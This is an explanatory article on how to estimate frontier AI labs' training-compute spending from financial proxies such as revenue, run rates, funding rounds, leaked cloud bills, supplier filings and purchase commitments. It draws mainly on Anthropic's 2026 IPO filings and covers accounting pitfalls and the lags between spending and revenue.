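# Forecasting what AI labs spend on training compute from financial indicators

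## What is being estimated and what the labs have published

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a company, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their work depends on "compute", which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. A lab uses compute to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers over a huge body of data until it performs well. It then needs more compute to run the finished model for as long as customers use it.

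Most frontier labs do not disclose what they spend on a training run. Anyone estimating the cost of a lab's largest run has to infer it from public financial figures: the lab's revenue, the sums it has raised, its suppliers' accounts, and the contracts it has signed. A financial proxy is a figure like these, used in place of an unpublished one.

Several groups want these estimates. People who forecast AI progress often chart it against training compute because they expect more compute to yield more capable models. Others ask whether the money will run out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, used Anthropic's building plans as a test case in its newsletter *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The estimates also have a use in policy. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath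 and colleagues (2026) propose ways to track how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Two of their metrics are the distribution of a company's compute across its uses and the capital share of its R&D spending (roughly, the share that goes to machines rather than staff). They consider both fairly easy for companies to track, and suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They recommend that outside organisations estimate the compute distribution from public sources.

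### From supplier capex to the largest run

"AI spending" in a headline can mean at least five different amounts. The table defines them from largest to smallest and gives each a value, in billions of dollars, for an invented lab that rents all its computing from one invented cloud company.

| Quantity | What it covers | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier capex | What the cloud company spends on chips, data centres and other long-lived assets, for all its customers and itself | 100 | 130 |
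| The lab's compute bill | All that the lab spends on computing, for every use | 10 | 20 |
| R&D compute | The part of the bill that goes on experiments, data generation and training | 6 | 9 |
| All final training runs | The training that produced the models the lab released | 1.5 | 3 |
| The largest run | The training that produced the most expensive of those models | 0.8 | 2.4 |

In the first year, the largest run's cost is 8% of the lab's compute bill and less than 1% of the supplier's capex. A forecaster who treats the whole compute bill as the cost of that run would overestimate it by a factor of more than twelve. The bill's growth rate also doesn't determine how fast the cost of the largest run grows. Between the two years, the compute bill doubles, but R&D compute grows by only half because serving customers takes a bigger share. The cost of the largest run triples because the lab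 puts most of its final training into one model.

Final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Labs also use R&D compute to run many small experiments, train models they never release, restart failed runs and generate training data with existing models.

The four amounts below supplier capex in the table are nested within one another, but they are not a subset of capex. Capex buys equipment that will last for years, while the lab's bill is a year's rent and includes the supplier's power costs and profit. Suppliers also have many other uses for the equipment. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected 2026 AI capex of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, at nearly $700 billion, and noted that some of this pays for future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems.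 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

The boundaries of the other quantities are also less clear than the table suggests. A training run may start in November and end in March, so its cost belongs to no single financial year. Staff at a lab use its finished models all day to write code, which is inference (running a finished model) even though it serves research. A lab's models may also run on computers it does not pay for. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models that it hosts itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats that computing as separate from OpenAI's own. OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from those products, and it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

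### The accounting

Suppose that in January a lab signs a contract for $12 billion of computing capacity. The capacity becomes available in July and the contract then runs for four years. The supplier wants $2 billion in advance. Three different figures for the same year follow from this one deal:

- The **commitment** is $12 billion, from the day of signing.
- The **cash paid** is $2 billion.
- The **expense** is $1.5 billion, because accountants recognise a cost when the company receives what it pays for, and the lab has had half a year of a service worth $3 billion a year.

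Expense is the figure closest to what forecasters want, because it tracks the compute the lab had available. Anthropic recognises this cost "as compute becomes available to us", according to its filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Now suppose that the lab buys $12 billion of chips instead of renting. The whole price is **capex** in the year of purchase, but the accounts spread it over the chips' useful life, and each year's portion is the **amortised cost**. With a four-year life and a July start, the amortised cost in the first year is again $1.5 billion. Four months of use accounts for $1 billion, so a training run that occupies a quarter of the chips for that long costs $250 million before electricity. The chips it ran on cost $3 billion to buy. One writer may report the purchase price as "the cost of the run" and another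 the amortised cost, and their figures will differ twelvefold even though neither has made a mistake.

The assumed lifetime matters a great deal, because owners pay for most of a data centre at the start. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion of capex for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre and only $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses. Spread evenly over four years, the capex comes to $9.5 billion a year; over six years, to about $6.3 billion. (Real schedules are more complicated, since buildings outlast chips.)

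Purchase and lease commitments are the figures the press reports most widely, and they are the easiest to misread. In its amended filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the third quarter and about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due in the twelve months after September.

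Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ, partly because they count different things. In late September, Reuters reported $518 billion, citing a draft of the prospectus (reprinted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, 2026). A month later, Bloomberg counted $417 billion, but only for agreements made since the end of 2025 (cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got roughly $800 billion, a sum that mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. Some of these contracts bind Anthropic whether or not it uses the capacity, but either side can end its contract with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027.

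On the income side, **revenue** is what a company earned from customers over a stated period. **Run rate** is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for instance one month's revenue times twelve. The two are nearly equal for a company that grows slowly, but they differ widely for AI labs. Anthropic's announced run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter about company filings. The gap has not closed since. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives revenue of $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026 and $16.8 billion for the last three of those months, which is a run rate of about $67 billion. A ratio of compute to revenue calculated with one measure will therefore give misleading estimates if applied to the other.

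Net loss is almost useless as a guide to compute spending. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value because Anthropic became more valuable, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, even though it spent no cash. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap of about $40 billion between the operating loss and the net loss.

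Even a clean expense figure is an imperfect measure of computing, because the price of computing varies. Anthropic attributed its return to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of capacity that it had secured through short-term commitments, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. Part of the rise in its bill that quarter therefore came from higher prices.

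### Who publishes what

Anthropic has published the most of any large lab. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, made the document public on 26 October and then amended it several times. The version cited matters because Anthropic left its total commitments and third-quarter revenue blank in October, and the 2 November amendment supplied the quarter's results, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still carries the standard warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

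Of the five quantities, the filing directly reports the compute bill, as a line for compute and infrastructure across all workloads. It also reports the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for paying customers. It does not report R&D compute. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving. The widely repeated figure of about two-thirds of the bill for R&D is an estimate by Tom's Hardware for the first half of 2026. It matches what remains of the bill after subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. That remainder also includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so two-thirds is a minimum for training, research and internal use combined, and R&D compute alone could be lower.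 The cost of final training runs, individually or combined, also has to be estimated.

OpenAI has filed nothing publicly, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors gives the headline figures as $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. Close to half of those costs, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and also an investor. This amount may differ from OpenAI's total spending on compute, because OpenAI may have paid other suppliers too, and the headline figures don't show whether every payment to Microsoft was for computing. They also don't separate research from serving.

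Two other OpenAI figures help a little. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026), but this is planned spending on all its compute, not a reported result. OpenAI has also disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or the computing capacity of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

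Two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published the most detailed figures. Their prospectuses for listing in Hong Kong let Epoch AI separate R&D compute from other compute, and both from staff costs. For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI had to rely on The Information's reports of the company's own projections, and could not separate out staff costs. The prospectuses thus give a rare direct look at R&D compute, though labs with a fraction of Anthropic's customers may divide their spending differently. Epoch AI doesn't break R&D compute down further, so these figures don't show the cost of final training runs either.

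SpaceX, which owns xAI, issued a prospectus before its share sale in June 2026. In it, SpaceX says that Anthropic, a competitor, will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres associated with xAI. By the time of Anthropic's October filing, the monthly figure at full delivery had risen to about $3.1 billion. This complicates any estimate for xAI, because part of the money spent on building those sites goes to equipment for a tenant. The rent is good evidence of Anthropic's future compute bill but almost no evidence of what xAI spends on training its own models.

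Google and Meta publish accounts only for the whole group. Both report capex, which puts them in the top row of the table, but they use the equipment for much more than frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are this wide because outsiders don't know how each parent company divides its chips between its lab, cloud customers and other AI products. For the same reason, even the labs' total compute spending has to be estimated.

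Disclosures by suppliers and investors fill some of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings with the US market regulator that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, when Anthropic had no public filings of its own. Most came from funds that held a stake in the company. Suppliers' disclosures are more relevant but very uneven. SpaceX gave a price per month. Google included its contract in a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars without naming the customer. Broadcom, which guarantees $29 billion of debt behind chips that Anthropic leases, referred to "a customer" in its regulatory filing but named Anthropic in the press release. CoreWeave announced a deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, that appears in none of its filings. Adding up suppliers' disclosures will therefore miss some contracts. Even a complete total would not equal a year's compute bill, because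 most of the entries are commitments.

### How large the gap is

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) audits 62 AI systems for public estimates of training compute. All 35 open-weight systems, whose finished models anyone can download, had an estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Costa notes that the sample is not a census, so the share of closed systems without an estimate (about 70%) should not be read as a rate for the whole industry. His values came mainly from Epoch AI's database, whose staff make estimates where developers publish nothing, so a missing value often means that these specialists had no estimate either.

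The compute figures are also not missing at random because, as Costa points out, whether one exists depends on how open the developer is, its disclosure habits and the date. Fitting a line through the systems with known compute to estimate the others assumes that labs that don't publish their compute spend similarly to those that do. Costa's sample has no data point to test this assumption for the closed models of 2026, which are the ones people most want to know about.

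Costa's audit also concerns computing rather than money. Researchers state training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. To convert this to dollars, they need the price of an hour of chip time and the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieved.

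## Choosing a financial indicator

Few closed models have a public compute estimate, so forecasters usually start from financial data. A good indicator moves with compute spending for a reason that will still hold next year. It is also published often enough to show changes, by a source with little to gain from exaggerating. None of the five candidates below meets all three conditions.

| Indicator | What it measures | How often it appears | Who might shade it |
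|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What a lab earned from customers | Run rates in many months; accounts every quarter once a lab is listed | A lab that is looking for investors wants it high |
| Money raised | Cash from investors, sometimes with cash they have only promised | A few times a year, in large jumps | The lab and its investors both like a large round |
| Leaked cloud bills | What a lab paid one supplier | Unpredictably | The person who leaks them, for reasons outsiders can't check |
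| Suppliers' filings | A supplier's contracts with a lab, or its stake in one | Every quarter, plus notices of large deals | Suppliers want to show strong demand, but they answer to a regulator |
| Purchase commitments | Payments a lab has promised for later years | When the parties sign, then quarterly for listed companies | Both parties gain from a large headline |

### Revenue

Revenue and compute spending affect each other. Customers' payments fund part of a lab's compute bill, and serving those customers uses compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Compute can also limit revenue. In a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A lab in that position earns more as soon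 as new capacity arrives, so a forecast of its revenue already contains an assumption about its compute.

Most published revenue figures for unlisted labs are run rates. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, notes that official accounting rules do not define the term and that companies use it differently. Some scale up recent bookings (orders that customers have placed) to a year instead of revenue.

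Even an accurately reported run rate overstates the annual revenue of a fast-growing company, by an amount that can be estimated. If a lab's run rate grows by a constant percentage each month, from S at the start of a year to E at the end, its revenue for the year is (E − S) / ln(E/S), where ln is the natural logarithm. You and Bye put Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end, which gives revenue of about $3.6 billion. If the run rate had risen in a straight line instead, revenue would have been $5 billion. The actual figure was nearly $4.6 billion, about half the year-end run rate, and more than 40% of it arrived in the last three months.

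The error is larger when revenue grows faster. If a company's revenue grows smoothly by 20% over a year, its year-end run rate is only about 9% above the year's revenue. If revenue triples, the gap is about 65%.

A series of run rates is much more useful than a single one. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, Zitron (2025) took the run rates that the press reported for Anthropic during 2025, divided each by twelve, and filled a gap in April with an assumed growth rate. He then added up the months from January to September and got $2.55 billion. Anthropic's amended filing, as reported by CNN Chile, gives $2.545 billion for the same nine months. The close match was partly luck, because Zitron counted an October report of a run rate "approaching" $7 billion as a full $7 billion for September. But the method is sound, and anyone can repeat it for another lab.

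An estimate of compute spending based on correct revenue figures can still be far off, because the ratio of revenue to compute spending changes. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that Anthropic earned $0.40 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A forecaster who applied the earlier ratio to the later quarter's exact revenue, $11.56 billion, would have estimated a compute bill of $28.9 billion, but the actual bill was about $5.6 billion.

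### Gross and net booking

Businesses can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In the second case, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a customer pays $100 this way, and Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. This is called gross booking. Under net booking, a lab records as revenue only the part it keeps.

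The choice depends on whether the lab is the principal in the sale, which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, or only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are.

Before 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and did not pay for the computing. Anthropic books all the revenue from cloud sales and pays for the computing, so the two arrangements differed in substance as well as in bookkeeping.

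This matters when a forecaster applies one lab's ratio of compute spending to revenue to another lab. For example, two hypothetical labs with identical customers and chips might each sell $100 of service directly and $100 through a cloud company, with every $100 of sales needing $40 of computing. The lab that follows Anthropic's practice reports $200 of revenue and an $80 compute bill, or 40 cents per dollar of revenue. The lab with OpenAI's old arrangement reports $120 of revenue and a $40 compute bill, or 33 cents per dollar. Applying the first lab's ratio to the second lab's revenue gives a compute bill of $48, which is 20% too high.

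Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales through cloud providers at $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of revenue. It also reports that Anthropic paid back about $351 million in fees, or about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Subtracting the fees from revenue would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 total by about 8%, which is within the 6–10% range that Axios attributes to a person familiar with the company's finances.

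The claim fits 2026 less well. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The increase alone equals about 17% of the half-year's revenue. Some of it may have gone to partners other than the cloud companies, but a correction for net booking should use fees from the period being corrected, not last year's percentage. Anthropic's compute figures don't need this correction because the company records these fees under sales, marketing and partnerships.

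### Money raised

A lab that spends more than it earns covers the difference with investors' money. Anthropic was in this position in 2024, when, by Zitron's calculation, it paid Amazon's cloud business alone about 226% of the highest estimate of its revenue. Funding then limited how much compute Anthropic could buy.

The limit can be very far from what a lab spends. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. It still held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the passage of the filing that thezvi quotes. These total $131.7 billion, or 93% of the amount raised. The remaining $9.4 billion is less than Anthropic's compute expense for the previous eighteen months, about $16 billion, so customers' payments must have covered much of that expense.

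Before Anthropic's accounts were public, the money it had raised was easy to mistake for money it had spent. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, wrote in a note ahead of the filing that Anthropic "has deployed $126.8 billion in total capital". The next quarter again shows that funding and compute spending are only loosely connected. Anthropic's total funding was still $141.1 billion on 30 September, and its cash and short-term investments had risen slightly to $131.9 billion, but its compute expense for those three months was larger than for the whole first half of the year.

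Funding headlines also tend to include money that is not new or does not go to the lab. Smalera notes that Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Adding up the announcements would count that $15 billion twice.

The stock market listing in November is a smaller example. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a total of more than $107 billion. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83, which comes to about $79 billion, and placed about $26 billion of shares privately. The founders sold a further 23 million shares for about $1.9 billion, but the company gets nothing from shares that existing holders sell, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even without the founders' part, the listing increased the total Anthropic had raised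 by about three-quarters, and a comparable jump in compute spending that week is implausible.

Money raised is therefore more useful for checking whether a lab can afford the forecast spending than for making the forecast. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the figures for a quick check. On 30 September, before it received any money from the listing, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments were nearly twice the payments due on its commitments in the following year.

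### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the money labs raise comes from companies that sell them computing. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the filing and had committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years (Fortune, 2026). The buyers in the $26 billion private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell cloud computing. Investors can also be customers. Microsoft and SoftBank, which have both invested in OpenAI, provided about 9% of its revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

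Critics call these deals circular, and they can lead a forecaster to count the same money twice. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab in January, and the lab spends all of it on that company's computing by December. The lab has used $5 billion of computing, but the press will have reported both a $5 billion investment and $5 billion of cloud sales, and a forecaster who adds the two will get $10 billion. Adding the cost of the chips that the cloud company bought to fulfil the contract would inflate the total further. A forecaster can avoid this by counting the money once, as the lab's compute expense, and treating the investment as the source of the money.

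A circular deal can still pay for real computing, but it weakens the case for using funding as separate evidence, since the investment and the purchase may come out of the same negotiation. New funding also doesn't always come before new compute. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's quarterly report shows that part of its deal with Anthropic is a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

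A supplier's stake in a lab can be worth far more than the supplier invested. Fortune put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper, based on Anthropic's February 2026 valuation. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025. Most of the $74 billion came from the stake rising in value, and Anthropic never received that money.

### Leaked cloud bills

A cloud bill is a more direct indicator of spending on training compute than revenue or funding, because it records purchases of computing. Zitron obtained figures for Anthropic's monthly spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS) from unnamed sources. This spending rose from $52.9 million in January 2024 to $518.9 million in September 2025. The total was $1.359 billion for 2024 and $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. These sums are cash paid after discounts and credits, and they cover every AWS product, including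 storage and databases.

They do not cover Google, which was Anthropic's other main cloud supplier at the time. The later filing makes it possible to measure what was missing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of 329%. That puts the same months of 2025 at about $4.4 billion. The Amazon bills were therefore about 60% of the total, and a reader who took them for the whole compute bill would have been about 40% too low. (The comparison is approximate, since the bills record cash and the filing records expense.)

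The leaked Amazon bills were a better guide to growth. Amazon's share of Anthropic's compute expense was about 62% in the first half of 2025 and about 60% in the third quarter, so the bills and the total grew at nearly the same rate. But nobody could have known this in 2025, and the growth rates would have diverged if Anthropic had moved a large workload from one supplier to the other.

Zitron also tried to explain the monthly changes, with much weaker evidence. He thought heavy users on fixed-price subscriptions were the likely cause of a $135 million rise in spending in September 2025, but added that training runs for two new models might have contributed. A monthly total is compatible with either explanation. Zitron has argued for years that generative AI is ruinously expensive, which is a reason to treat his interpretation with care, although his totals are well within the expenses Anthropic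 later filed.

The other drawback is that a leak can't be updated. The monthly series ends in September 2025, before the period when Anthropic's bill grew most.

### Suppliers' filings and purchase commitments

When a lab rents computing, its expense is a supplier's revenue, and a listed supplier has to report to a regulator. The most informative case so far is SpaceX's prospectus, which disclosed $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic. That is $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Readers of the prospectus had good reason to expect a steep rise in Anthropic's compute bill when it appeared, months before Anthropic published any accounts.

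Smalera values the contract at more than $40 billion, roughly the monthly price multiplied by the number of months, but neither company has promised the full amount because either can leave early. Secondary accounts disagree about what Anthropic is renting. Smalera describes exclusive access to one data centre, Colossus 1, while Cape Fear Advisors, citing the prospectus, describes capacity across two. It is worth checking such details in the filing itself, and checking it again later, since the monthly price had more than doubled by October.

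Readers can sometimes identify a customer that a supplier does not name. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that OpenAI uses, wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The identification is convincing, but it adds little to an estimate of OpenAI's spending because Nvidia gave no amount.

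A lab's capex is a poor substitute for these disclosures if the lab rents its compute. *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) reports capex of $482 million for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when its compute bill was $8.95 billion.

Purchase commitments are the indicator most firmly linked to spending, because the contract obliges the lab to pay as capacity arrives. They also give the earliest warning. They are much less reliable for estimating the current year's bill, and the estimate can be too high or too low. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a twenty-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts of capacity, but delivery starts in late 2027, so the lease adds nothing to Anthropic's compute expense for 2026. Conversely, a forecaster working from a list of multi-year contracts would have missed the short-term capacity that Anthropic used in the third quarter, which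 was about half the quarter's bill based on the figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

Published totals can also leave out long-term obligations. Anthropic's stated total of $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company estimated it might pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026).

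### Grading a figure

Most estimates combine several indicators, and the figures behind them vary a lot in quality. The table sorts these figures by origin, from strongest to weakest, with an example of each for Anthropic.

| Grade | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 | Another lab may define the item differently |
| Company statement | Run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 | The company chooses the measure and the moment |
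| Counterparty filing | $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX | It covers one contract, and the terms may change |
| Leak | $2.66 billion to AWS in January–September 2025 | Outsiders can't check the source, and parts may be missing |
| Analyst's guess | Cloud sales of roughly $1 billion in 2025 | One wrong assumption can decide the result |

The order is a starting point. The monthly price in SpaceX's prospectus is probably more reliable than a run rate in a press release, because SpaceX faces legal consequences for false statements in the prospectus and "run rate" has no fixed meaning. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited, so they rank slightly below the annual accounts.

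To grade a figure:

1. **Find its origin.** Ten articles that repeat one leak are one piece of evidence. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) says that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion in October. The Paypers took this from Reuters, which had it from an unnamed source, who was describing what OpenAI had told investors while it was seeking their money. The right grade is a leak of a company statement, from a company with a motive to impress.
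2. **Keep the qualifying words.** "Approaching" marks an upper limit, "more than" a lower one, and "up to" often means that conditions apply. The same report says that OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of 2026. If someone drops the word "projected", a hope for December becomes a fact about October.
3. **Write down what it covers.** For revenue, this means the period and whether the lab books cloud sales gross or net. For compute, it means which suppliers are included and whether the figure is cash, expense or commitment.
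4. **Give a calculated figure the grade of its weakest input.** Epoch AI started from a report that Anthropic had paid cloud partners $360 million of shared revenue in 2025, which was very close to the $351 million that Reuters later derived from the draft filing. It then assumed that the partners kept 20–40% of each sale, and concluded that cloud sales were roughly $1 billion. They were $2.16 billion, because the partners had kept only about 16%. The leak was accurate, but the result was still an analyst's guess.
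5. **Attach a range, and widen it if the source has an interest.** Epoch AI allows for an error of about 20% either way in press reports of Anthropic's yearly compute spending. For the electric power of Anthropic's data centres it had to rely on a memo that OpenAI, a direct rival, wrote for its own investors. The memo gave 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI used a range from 1.0 to 1.9.

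## How far compute spending leads or follows revenue and investment

Once a financial figure has a grade and a range, a forecaster still has to decide which period's compute spending to estimate from it. This depends on the lag, which is the time between a change in the indicator and the matching change in compute spending. The lag is positive if the indicator changes first and negative if spending does. A wrong lag causes little error for a company growing 5% a year, but the error increases with the growth rate. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in the same period of 2025. At that rate, getting the lag wrong by six months changes the estimate by a factor of about 3.6, the square root of 13.

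The lag between a financial indicator and compute spending depends on the indicator. Investment and signed purchase commitments usually come before the spending, so their lags are positive. The lag for revenue can be negative, as when a lab orders capacity for customers it hopes to win next year, or positive, as when it rents extra chips because demand has outrun its supply. Anthropic spent on compute for both reasons in 2026.

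### From funding to revenue

The table follows a batch of computing capacity from the money behind it to the revenue it helps to earn.

| Step | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Funding to order | No fixed time; one negotiation may settle both |
| Order to usable capacity | Almost no time at a finished data centre; 12–18 months for Anthropic's advance purchases; two years or more for some later capacity |
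| Delivered chips to working chips (part of the step above) | About six weeks to six months |
| R&D use to model release | Varies, and labs seldom publish the dates |
| Model release to revenue | Customers who pay by use can start the same day |

A lab's funding and purchase commitments can both rise before it spends much of the money. In the first half of 2026, when Anthropic announced its $65 billion round, its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to about $265.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. But it had spent little of the money it had raised, and thezvi puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. A large round probably makes suppliers more willing to sign long contracts, but it doesn't determine when the lab will pay them.

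The time from order to usable capacity depends mostly on what has already been built. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre was complete before Anthropic agreed to rent it in May 2026, so SpaceX only had to hand over working chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has also reserved $125–150 billion of capacity that should become available between 2028 and 2031. TeraWulf's lease, signed in July 2026 for delivery in late 2027, has a lead time close to the 12–18 months that Anthropic gives for its advance purchases.

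Capacity also tends to arrive in stages. In late 2025 Meta agreed to rent computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company, for $14.2 billion, or about $2.3 billion a year at full delivery. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show only two customers that each made up more than 10% of its revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. That would put Meta at no more than 10%, or at most $800 million a year. A forecaster who assumed full delivery from the start would have estimated Meta's payments at nearly three times that limit.

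Between delivery and use, someone has to assemble and install the servers. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters from the date the chip company books the sale, but notes that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave once gave about three months for installation and had cut this to weeks by late 2025, but overheating racks held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months early that year. The 12–18 months for Anthropic's advance purchases already include this period, so adding it would count it twice.

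The typical delay between buying a chip and using it can mislead forecasters even when it is correct. In an example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are used almost immediately. Suppose that buyers owned 100 such chips last December and bought another 200 this year. By this December, about 167 are in use: the first 100 and a third of the new ones. A forecaster who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would count only 100.

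New compute capacity can earn a lab money in two ways. A lab that is short of compute can use new chips to serve waiting customers immediately, so spending and revenue rise together. If it uses them for research, the revenue comes only after it releases a new model. That delay is the least certain part of the sequence, because it includes experiments before the final training run and testing after it.

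### Revenue per compute dollar

Anthropic's quarterly figures show how much revenue and compute spending can diverge. The table, in billions of dollars, uses figures that Tom's Hardware, Financial Express and Hindustan Times took from the filings. It also uses the Wall Street Journal's total of $7.3 billion for compute in 2025, which thezvi quotes. The compute figures for the second half of 2025 are approximate because they are differences between rounded totals.

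| Quarter | Revenue | Compute bill | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.37 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.1 | $0.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.7 |

Anthropic links the rise to $2.08 with capacity it had bought 12–18 months ahead. Its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so when demand surged, revenue rose much faster than the compute bill. Capacity bought that far ahead for the second quarter of 2026 would have been ordered between October 2024 and June 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was $0.37 billion, and its compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 was 15 times that. Some of the capacity behind that bill came from the much later SpaceX deal, but revenue at the time of ordering was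 clearly a poor guide to the size of the orders.

Expected revenue is a more plausible guide to compute spending. Suppose a lab earned $2 billion last year, expects $10 billion next year and wants to spend 60 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, so it orders $6 billion of capacity. It will earn $1.67 per dollar of compute if revenue is $10 billion as expected, $3.33 if revenue is $20 billion, and $0.83 if revenue is $5 billion. The lab spends $6 billion in all three cases, and the ratio changes because of errors in its forecast. Next year's actual revenue may therefore also be a poor guide to this year's spending.

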